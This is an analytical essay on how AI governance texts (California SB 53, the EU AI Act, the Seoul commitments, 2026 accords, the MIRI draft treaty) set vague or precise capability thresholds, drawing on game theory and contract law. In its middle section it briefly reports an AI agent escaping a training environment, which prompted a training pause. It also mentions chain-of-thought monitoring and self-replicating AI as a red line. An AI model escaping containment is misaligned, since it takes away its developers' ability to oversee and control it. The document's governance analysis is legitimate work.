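# Vague and precise capability thresholds in AI governance agreements

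## What a capability threshold is and what makes one vague

Agreements on advanced artificial intelligence often tie duties to what an AI system can do. For example, a company may promise, or be required by law, to test a model, guard it more closely or stop training it once the model has certain abilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such a duty begins. It is one kind of trigger, meaning a condition in an agreement that brings a duty into force. Other triggers include dates and accidents. Since about 2023, governments and companies have put capability thresholds into laws, summit declarations and companies' own published policies, known as safety frameworks. Some of these thresholds are numbers, and others are phrases such as "frontier models" that people must interpret before applying.

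Two triggers from the United States show the difference between a precise threshold and a vague one. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts duties on developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Engineers call this quantity training compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to "covered frontier models" before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The administration reportedly finished the scheme in August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a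 think tank, describes the covered models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

Suppose a company trains a model using 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It is the best in the world at finding flaws in software, about level with its rivals at mathematics, and a year behind them at everything else. The model falls 20 per cent short of the California statute's threshold, and any two people who have seen the training logs will agree on that. They may disagree about whether the phrase covers it. Must the model match its rivals at everything, or is one field enough? Do models that a rival has built but not released count among "today's most advanced"? Does "today" mean the day someone wrote the phrase or the day someone applies it? Now suppose a less skilled company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that nobody would call advanced.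 That model is above the statute's threshold but doesn't fit the phrase.

The California line is a precise threshold because it specifies a measure, a value and a way of measuring, so two honest readers would classify nearly every system the same way. The phrase is a vague threshold because it leaves some borderline systems that honest readers may classify differently. A threshold's precision doesn't determine whether it is good. In the example, the number doesn't cover the model that is best at hacking, while the phrase at least refers to what its drafters were worried about.

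### What a threshold can measure

Drafters can base a threshold on four main things, which are training compute, test scores, described capabilities and estimated risk. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers three of these and treats test scores as part of capabilities.

Compute is the easiest threshold measure to count, but it is a proxy for the capability or danger that matters. The Frontier Model Forum thinks it works at best as a first filter, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous and some large models are harmless.

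Some thresholds describe a capability. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Companies use this kind of threshold more than any other in their safety frameworks. The Forum considers it a workable compromise because it is more closely linked to risk than compute is and easier to assess than risk itself. But the words "clear" and "highly" both leave borderline cases, which is why thresholds based on test scores should be treated separately. If drafters start with the description "can help a novice make a pathogen" and add which test the assessor must run, with what tools and time, and what score counts as a pass, most of the borderline cases disappear. If they stop at the description, the assessor makes all those choices later, quite possibly after seeing the results.

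A risk threshold limits the estimated probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour and check it against a long record of flights. AI has no such record, and the Forum calls risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement". A risk threshold can also be vague even when it is stated as a number. If a clause forbids any model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a thousand people, but the parties haven't agreed how to estimate that chance, two competent assessors could easily produce estimates a hundredfold apart. The Forum also describes a newer variant, which it traces to a framework that Meta published in February 2025. The developer lists outcomes it will not tolerate and the scenarios that lead to them, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

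A complete trigger has five parts: a measure, a value, a method of measuring, someone to decide whether a system has crossed the threshold, and a consequence. SB 53 has all five. The measure is training compute and the value is 10²⁶. The method counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which matters because developers now do much of their training after the first run. The developer first decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and the state's attorney general can go to court if the developer gets it wrong. The consequence is that the developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

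A threshold value is much less useful without a method for counting compute, because someone who counts only the first training run and someone who counts everything can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold they both accept. A trigger can also include a number that doesn't determine which models it covers. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law identifies high-performance systems by a combination of compute, capability and effect on society, with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point. The same article reports a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation, for an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, paired with "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art". The compute band is nearly precise, but the trigger as a whole is vague because it doesn't specify how far beyond the prior state of the art a model must be, or in which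 capabilities.

### What vagueness is not

*Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) calls a word precise if it picks out a well-defined set of objects and vague if it does not. "Above six feet" gives less information about a man's height than "six foot two", but it is precise because it picks out a definite set of people. "Tall" is vague because no definite set of people counts as tall. A threshold can likewise be coarse and still precise. For example, a treaty that divided all AI models into two groups at 10²⁶ FLOP would have a precise threshold, even though it would ignore nearly everything else known about the models.

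Unlike "above six feet," the word "tall" is vulnerable to the sorites paradox, an old puzzle about small steps. Anyone ten feet high is tall, and if someone is tall, so is a person a thousandth of an inch shorter. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a person one inch high is tall. The same problem arises in describing an AI system as matching the most advanced models. If we start with a system that clearly does and undo its training one step at a time, no single step seems big enough to change the description, yet we end with an untrained network that produces noise.

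Ambiguity is a separate defect that drafters can fix more easily. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. "Frontier model" has at least two in current use. In California it means a model above a compute threshold, and in the think tank's description it means a model that keeps up with the leaders. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but the second would still be vague because nobody has said how close to the leaders a model must be.

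A threshold can be worded precisely even though, as defenders of vague thresholds often rightly point out, nobody knows where the danger begins. Lawmakers define "child" by a birthday, as Lipman notes, without believing that anyone becomes an adult in a single day. An exact line can still be arbitrary or in the wrong place. Negotiators may also have a fair idea where the danger lies and still choose a vague word such as "appropriate".

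Discretion is the hardest of these to distinguish from vagueness. Some agreements leave the decision to a named decision-maker. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as one that carries systemic risk. A developer may be unable to predict the Commission's decision, but once it is made, the model's status is on record and no longer borderline. If an agreement uses a vague phrase and names no one to apply it, each signatory decides its own case, and no one's reading takes precedence.

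### Why precise language ought to win when interests coincide

Lipman argues that people who want the same thing have no good reason to be vague when they could be precise, at least none that standard game theory can express. His model has two players. The first observes a fact, h, and sends one of a limited stock of messages. The second hears the message without seeing h and picks an action. Both then receive the same payoff, which depends on h and on the action. Lipman calls the first player's language precise if a given h always produces the same message, since each message then stands for a definite set of facts. It is vague if the first player randomises, so that the same h sometimes gets one word and sometimes another, roughly as people might call a man of borderline height "tall" about half the time.

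To prove this, let V* be the highest average payoff that the two players can reach by any means, and suppose that a vague language reaches it. Wherever the first player mixes two messages, both must do equally well, because if one did worse, dropping it would raise the payoff above V*. So the first player can always send the same one of the two without lowering the payoff. Repeating this wherever there is mixing produces a precise language that still reaches V*. Vagueness therefore never beats precision, and Lipman adds that it does strictly worse outside unusual cases.

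An invented example shows how much vagueness can reduce the benefit of a threshold. Let h be how dangerous a model is, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Halting the model is worth 2h − 1 to everyone, which is a gain if h is above one half and a loss if it is below. Letting it run is worth nothing. An assessor says either "dangerous" or "safe", and a regulator halts the model if the assessor says "dangerous". If the assessor says "dangerous" exactly when h exceeds one half, the average benefit is the integral of 2h − 1 from one half to 1, which is 1/4. If the assessor uses the word loosely, saying it with probability h, the average benefit is the integral of h(2h − 1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The loose usage loses a third of the benefit, even though the assessor is honest and the regulator responds as well as anyone could.

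Lipman answers three obvious objections. The first is that nobody can measure h exactly. He replies that the assessor should then report exactly how confident she is, because the theorem applies to beliefs as well as heights. The second is that the right line depends on context. Lipman replies that each context can have its own line, with "tall" starting at 15 inches for a newborn and at six foot ten for a professional basketball player. An AI agreement could likewise set one value for hacking and another for biology, or lower its compute figure every year. The third is that people learn words from examples and never see the boundary. For height, Lipman points to the dictionary and the tape measure. That answer also works for training compute, but much less well for an ability like deceiving an overseer, which has no agreed measure.

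None of this proves that vague clauses are foolish. People everywhere speak vaguely and plainly find it useful, so Lipman concludes that something is wrong with the models. He doesn't claim to know why language is vague, and the whole abstract of his paper reads "I don't know." He suspects that vague words are easier to use, or that people have only a vague view of the world to begin with. The first explanation fits conversation better than treaties, because negotiators have lawyers and weeks to argue over a single adjective, and they know how to write a number when they want one.

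Two of Lipman's other possible explanations for vagueness fit agreements much better. The first is conflicting interests. His argument assumes that speaker and listener share interests, and he grants that a speaker whose aims differ from the listener's may want to hide something. He also cites work by Kris De Jaegher and by Andreas Blume and Oliver Board in which noise in the channel between such players helps information get through. Rival AI companies and rival states have sharply conflicting interests. The second explanation is that the parties cannot foresee everything. Lipman suggests that contracts ask for "appropriate care" or for action "with all due speed" because the parties fear circumstances they cannot yet imagine and do not want an exact clause to trap them. He thought no plausible model of such contracts existed. So when a capability threshold is vague even though a measure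 was available, the most likely explanations are that the parties want different things or that they distrust their own foresight, and both can easily be true of the same clause.

### Six texts from vague to precise

The table lists six recent texts in rough order. The judge and the consequence have separate columns because a text can be vague about the trigger but quite definite about the consequence.

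| Text | Trigger | Who judges | What follows | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China talk of "joint guardrails", November 2026 | None stated | Nobody | Nothing specified | None in law |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | "Frontier models", no level given | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Controls, audits, repair of faults | "Morally binding" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Frontier models", no level given | Outside evaluators "where appropriate"; national authorities | Disclosure, testing, means of shutdown | Diplomatic statement |
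| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Intolerable" risk, at thresholds each company sets | The company, with outside input | Reduce the risk, or do not build or deploy | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Law |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer, then attorney general and courts | Published reports, incident reports, safety framework | Law |

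The vaguest commitments have almost no written text. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this. Earlier, in May, Bessent had announced a coming protocol to keep "the most advanced models" away from terrorists, according to GCSP. That wording identifies a danger but does not specify which models are covered.

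Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control to which it commits each company: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. However, the fullest account of the accord's wording, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), contains no level of capability and no definition of "frontier". The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore give a clean report on a model of any capability, provided the monitoring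 worked.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and write better standards as models advance. The standards are therefore an open term, which is a value or definition that parties knowingly leave to settle later. Trump called the pact morally binding. Mascellino points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that it names no auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws that leaves room for a tougher regime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

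Six weeks later, nine governments and nine companies had signed the Paris Call, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its trigger is no more precise than the Accord's, because "frontier models" is again undefined. The central promise is qualified twice in one sentence: developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". They also promise to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, but name no condition for using them. The Call also has an open term, a common evaluation framework that the signatories undertake to establish. Yet the same document records a consensus on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Government.nl classifies it as a diplomatic statement, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*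 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, come closer to a real threshold, but indirectly. Each company commits to set its own thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to check whether its models have crossed them. "Intolerable" is as vague as "tall", but a company that keeps the promise has to publish something more exact, so the precision of the arrangement depends on what each company writes. No law enforces the commitments, but their consequence is the most drastic of the six, since a company that cannot keep the risk below its own threshold commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

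The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines its threshold in words and adds a compute figure to help apply it. The Act's heavier duties fall on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is almost the same wording as the think tank's description of covered frontier models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission may reject the argument, designate models below the figure, and amend the figure later. Most developers can therefore tell whether the heavier duties apply to them, and the Commission decides the doubtful cases.

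SB 53 has no such phrase behind its number, so it is at the precise end. The two laws still disagree about the imaginary model of 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Both thresholds classify it clearly, but at most one of them can be set at the right level. The model is eight times the European threshold and a fifth below the Californian one, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under California's frontier rules.

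The two laws are the only binding texts in the table and the only ones with a numerical threshold. Six texts are too few to show why, but the reason may simply be that a legislature has to tell people in advance what they can be fined for. A developer that crosses either threshold must test, report and take precautions, but crossing it does not by itself oblige anyone to stop. Companies promise to stop only in the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose the threshold at which it would do so.

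## The case for fixing a number in advance

None of these six texts combines a number with a duty to stop. People who want a number fixed in advance usually want both in the same clause. The most complete version is a treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and published with commentary as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

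The commentary's one-sentence case for numerical thresholds is that quantitative caps are common in treaties, "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language".

### What a number does for the parties

Punishing a breach usually takes several parties, and each will hesitate if it doubts that the others will join in. Suppose five states agree to impose sanctions on anyone who trains a "dangerously capable" model, but only if all five think someone has. If each state independently has a 70 per cent chance of judging a borderline model dangerous, the chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Now suppose the agreement instead sets the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, and each state receives the training logs and has a 99 per cent chance of reading them correctly. The chance that all five recognise a breach rises to about 95 per cent.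 Real governments talk to each other, so their judgements wouldn't be independent and the gap would probably be smaller. But with a numerical threshold, each state also knows what the others will conclude from the logs, which it needs to know before committing to anything expensive.

A number is also harder to reinterpret under pressure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position, with a policy against "intolerable" risk, could sincerely decide that the risk was tolerable after all. A defence ministry could do the same on hearing that a rival was close. If the agreement sets the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, they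 can still break the rule or ask to change it, but they can't do either by changing how they read a word.

A numerical threshold only works if its terms are tightly defined. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a "training run" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Developers must count operations both in the format they used and as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, then use the higher figure, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the count. The draft's definition of superintelligence is much harder to apply, because it covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which would be too dangerous to test. The parties therefore presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, and nobody has to prove what the developer intended or what the model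 could have done.

Another argument for settling the number early is that the parties don't yet know whom it will hurt. While two companies both think they might fall behind, each has some reason to want a sensible limit. Once one is clearly ahead, it will want a higher limit, and its rivals will want one just below the leader's latest model. For AI, this is the weakest argument for fixing a number in advance, because developers already know their own position and can guess a good deal about everyone else's. The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem by setting its limit so low that the leading developers had already passed it.

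Finally, inspectors can work backwards from a numerical limit to the size of cluster that matters, which they couldn't do from a term like "dangerously capable". The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

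### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, let officials examine its code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training runs above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement.

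Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A rule against training has to be applied before the training starts, when the model can't yet be tested but the developer can estimate how much compute the training will use.

Scher and colleagues chose low numbers on purpose. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the draft's limit. One of their two main reasons is that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. The other is that algorithms keep improving, and each year reaching a given level of ability has taken about a third as much compute as the year before. At that rate, a model trained with exactly 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the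 agreement would match one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

A fixed number isn't enough by itself, so Scher and colleagues add a ban on research into better training algorithms, while conceding that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the average trend. They cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

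The drafters call their numbers best guesses, as does *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the same text. Both versions suggest that a real treaty might leave such details to later documents. Both also fix the limits only until a council changes them. In the earlier version, a majority of the council's 15 members can do this, while in the later one the council begins with only the United States and China, and either can block a change. Both versions let a director-general change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

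### Numbers that differ by a factor of ten thousand

Other people who want a number have chosen very different ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most regulate models above some amount of training compute. The proposals in the table come from the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, from Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, from a group led by Robert Trager, and from the campaign group PauseAI. The table also includes the MIRI draft and the two laws for comparison.

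| Text | Rules begin (FLOP) | Only a joint international laboratory may train above | Nobody may train above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | None given | 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None given | None given |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
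| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None given | None given |

Proposals for international agreements set starting limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a factor of ten thousand. Some of that spread is harmless, because a limit that triggers a report can sensibly be lower than one that triggers a ban. But the limits in the two outright bans also differ by a factor of 25. Bilge would let an international laboratory train models that Scher and colleagues would forbid everyone to train.

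Some of the proposals are only partly precise. PauseAI's threshold also covers models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4", a condition that the group admits may be hard to enforce. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues want similar tiers but define them as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk.

Scholefield and colleagues use their number more cautiously. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A mistake in the number would do less harm here than in the MIRI draft, because a harmless model above the threshold would face an audit rather than a ban. But the decision with the highest stakes, whether to pause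 development, would depend on the vague term "unacceptable".

The reviewed proposals also provide for revising their numbers. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a revision every couple of months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit will be out of date by a factor of three after a year, but by only about 20 per cent after two months. Frequent revision keeps the limit closer to the level that is dangerous, but it also gives developers more chances to lobby for a higher one.

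The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known public demand for fixed limits, contains no numbers. More than 200 public figures launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that AI must never cross. The organisers' examples included AI that copies itself without human approval or controls nuclear weapons. Limits like these forbid a behaviour or use, and some could be precise without a number. For example, a ban on giving AI the authority to launch a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to apply. But banning AI that is *able* to copy itself requires a test and a pass mark, which the call left to governments.

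### OpenAI's scale has no limit on it yet

In November 2026 the idea of a shared numerical limit gained support from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. OpenAI published its own scores along with the essay.

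*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's call for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Pachocki asks for an industry standard that specifies a first limit and what developers must achieve before going beyond it.

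In the passage, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. This is a forecast, and he doesn't ask anyone to stop at 0.7 or at a safer distance above it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, likewise reports that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

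Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They support perplexity as the measure and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

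Of the five parts of a complete trigger, the two essays together provide a measure and a consequence, since a developer that reached the limit would have to wait. They don't specify a value or a judge, and the companies would still have to agree on a method. The condition for moving on is also unclear, because a developer couldn't tell from "sufficient safeguards" or a "concrete milestone" when the wait was over. The measure also doesn't match the goal. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity doesn't measure how a model compares with people, so someone would have to work out which score corresponds to which margin over human ability.

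Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". This describes the text about right but is a little unfair to the proposal. Three OpenAI employees said soon after Pachocki's essay that it wasn't meant as a specific rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records that Altman also connected it to the White House Accord, in which the companies had promised to write better standards. A shared scale could help define those standards. But until someone sets the limit at a specific value, no developer can cross it or be accused by outsiders of crossing it.

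Choosing the value may be harder now that the companies know how they would score. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token score would put Anthropic significantly closer to any common limit. OpenAI's staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. Davidmanheim objects that a good-faith proposal wouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

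### If the number is wrong

The main objection to fixing a number is that a wrong one does harm in either direction. If the limit is too high, a developer can build something dangerous while obeying the rules, and everyone else may relax because it obeyed them. If it is too low, people needlessly go without useful systems. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft gives up beneficial AI capabilities, imposes costs on industry and surrenders the American lead.

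There is also little evidence that anyone can pick the right value. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its perplexity scores, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Yudkowsky wants development to halt, so he isn't arguing for a looser rule. But if he is right, it would be hard to set the limit just short of the danger.

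Defenders of a fixed number reply that this ignorance is the reason to choose a low one. Scher and colleagues want conservative limits "rather than risk overshooting catastrophic thresholds", and note that the parties can modify the limits after the agreement takes effect. Altman makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, writing that its limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases", in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

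The best limit depends on how much worse it is to set it too high than too low. Suppose that danger begins somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Each order of magnitude by which the limit is too low loses 1 unit of benefits, and each by which it is too high causes *k* units of harm. The expected loss is lowest when the chance that danger begins below the limit is 1/(1 + *k*). If the two mistakes are equally bad (*k* = 1), that chance is one half and the best limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. If setting the limit too high is 99 times worse, the chance is 1 per cent and the best limit is just above 10²⁴ FLOP. Two people with the same evidence can therefore choose limits almost a hundredfold apart. Someone who thinks that too high a limit could mean extinction will choose one at the bottom of the range, as the MIRI drafters do.

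Scher and colleagues also have a good argument that only a limit that starts too low is easy to correct. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people using those models, so the draft restricts only further training. If one of them had turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, lowering the limit afterwards wouldn't have removed it from people's computers. Governments that start too low lose time and money, but they can still train the models later.

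Raising the limit may be harder than this reply suggests. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block an increase, perhaps because the halt suited it strategically. Either could also block a reduction, which the parties might need more often if algorithms kept improving despite the research ban. Making the number easier to change would reduce the risk of deadlock, but a company or government that couldn't reinterpret the limit would then work to get it raised.

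The draft does allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. These exceptions mean a cautious threshold would block less useful work, but they depend on the director-general deeming the activity safe. The conditions for ending the halt are even less precise. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is a strong field with "a years-long track record" of solving problems. They don't say how many years, or who would decide that the record was good enough.

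## The case for leaving the trigger open

Even the MIRI draft leaves open when its halt should end. Others would also leave open the level of capability at which duties begin, because nobody yet knows where the danger starts. They also have reasons that would apply even if capability could be measured perfectly.

Corporate lawyers were arguing about vague and precise triggers long before anyone drafted an AI threshold. When one company agrees to buy another, the contract usually lets the buyer walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. As Choi and Triantis (2010) point out in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, the parties could replace that phrase with a fall in the target's share price or revenue, which anyone can check easily. Some contracts do use numbers. The buyers of Goodman Global, for example, could withdraw unless its 2007 earnings,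 by a common accounting measure, reached $255 million. After the attacks of September 2001, and again after the financial crisis of 2008, lawyers predicted that more contracts would include such numbers, but merging companies kept using the vague phrase in deals worth billions of dollars. Drafting costs can't explain much of this, because a number is easy to write down.

### Waiting for better information

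Parties that leave a trigger open can decide later, when they know more. Economists call this benefit "option value." A hypothetical example shows how large it can be and how easily the parties can lose it.

Two governments are negotiating a trigger. Danger begins at either a low or a high level of capability, and they think both are equally likely. A trigger at the right level is worth 10 to each government. If they set it too low, they are safe but do without useful systems, and each gets 4. If they set it too high, each loses 10. If they leave it open, they will find out where danger begins and then either agree on the right level or fail to agree, in which case each loses 5.

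| Choice | Danger begins low | Danger begins high | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix it low | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Fix it high | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leave it open and later agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it open and fall out | −5 | −5 | −5 |

If *p* is the chance that the parties fall out, an open trigger is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*. This exceeds the 7 from a low trigger only if *p* is below 20 per cent.

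The better choice depends on where the parties think the danger begins. If they are 90 per cent sure that it begins at a low level, a low trigger is worth 9.4, and an open trigger is better only if the chance of falling out is below 4 per cent. People who think like the MIRI drafters therefore have little reason to leave the trigger open. With these payoffs, an open trigger is never the better choice once the chance of falling out is above about 31 per cent, whatever the parties believe about the danger.

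The example also assumes that the parties are certain to learn where danger begins. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of learning it, and would otherwise settle for the low trigger, leaving the trigger open is better only if the chance of their falling out is below about 11 per cent.

AI developers learn a lot by testing each new generation of models, but they have to build the models first. The evidence that settles where danger begins could therefore be the accident that the parties wanted to prevent. It could also start a dispute, because a test that shows where danger begins also shows whose model is nearest to that point, and that company or country will have the strongest reason to challenge the test. The parties could avoid some of these problems by setting a low numerical threshold now and revising it later.

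In *The Design of International Agreements*, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2003) argues that flexibility is not a good reason for states to make weak commitments. He is discussing agreements that aren't legally binding, but the objection applies equally to vague ones. A state wants flexibility for itself but a firm commitment from its partner. If both have flexibility, either may leave when that suits it, even if leaving harms its partner more than it benefits itself. States that expect surprises can write a binding agreement with an exit clause, an emergency exception or an amendment procedure.

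The objection is strong, but it assumes that the parties can agree on a first version to amend. Often that is the hard part.

### Disagreement over who bears the cost

Any numerical threshold restricts some parties more than others. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP stops a developer that is about to train something larger, while a rival at 10²⁵ can keep scaling up for another year or two. The two may therefore disagree about where to set the limit even if both want one.

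Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this kind of disagreement. Two states must first choose between two possible deals and then keep the one they choose. Under its favourite deal, the first state gets *x* a year and the second gets 1 − *x*. Under the other deal the first state gets only *y*, and the second gets 1 − *y*. Until one of them gives way, they lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year. Both discount the future at a rate *r*, so a low *r* means that they are patient. Neither knows when the other will give in. If neither does so at once, the average wait is

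(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Let *x* be 1, *y* be 0 and both costs be 5. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the average wait is one year. It rises to five years if the states are more patient and the rate is 2 per cent, or if the rate stays at 10 per cent but each state's cost of holding out is 1 instead of 5.

Earlier theorists thought patience helped cooperation, because states that care about the future have more to fear from retaliation if they cheat. Fearon agrees that patience makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes states bargain harder, because they lose less by waiting and care more about terms they will have to live with for decades. The more confident they are that an agreement will hold, the more reason they have to fight over its terms.

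An open trigger could break the standoff by letting the states sign an agreement without settling which of the two deals it is. This extends Fearon's argument, since he doesn't model vague clauses. Under such an agreement, AI developers could start reporting incidents or admitting inspectors while they are still arguing about the limit.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. It allows only two deals, whereas negotiators can choose any compute limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Most bargaining models predict that parties who can choose an intermediate deal and know each other's position will settle at once. Long delays are still possible when each side hides how much it needs a deal, as AI companies often do. The model also assumes that waiting hurts both sides, but a developer that is pulling ahead may be happy to wait.

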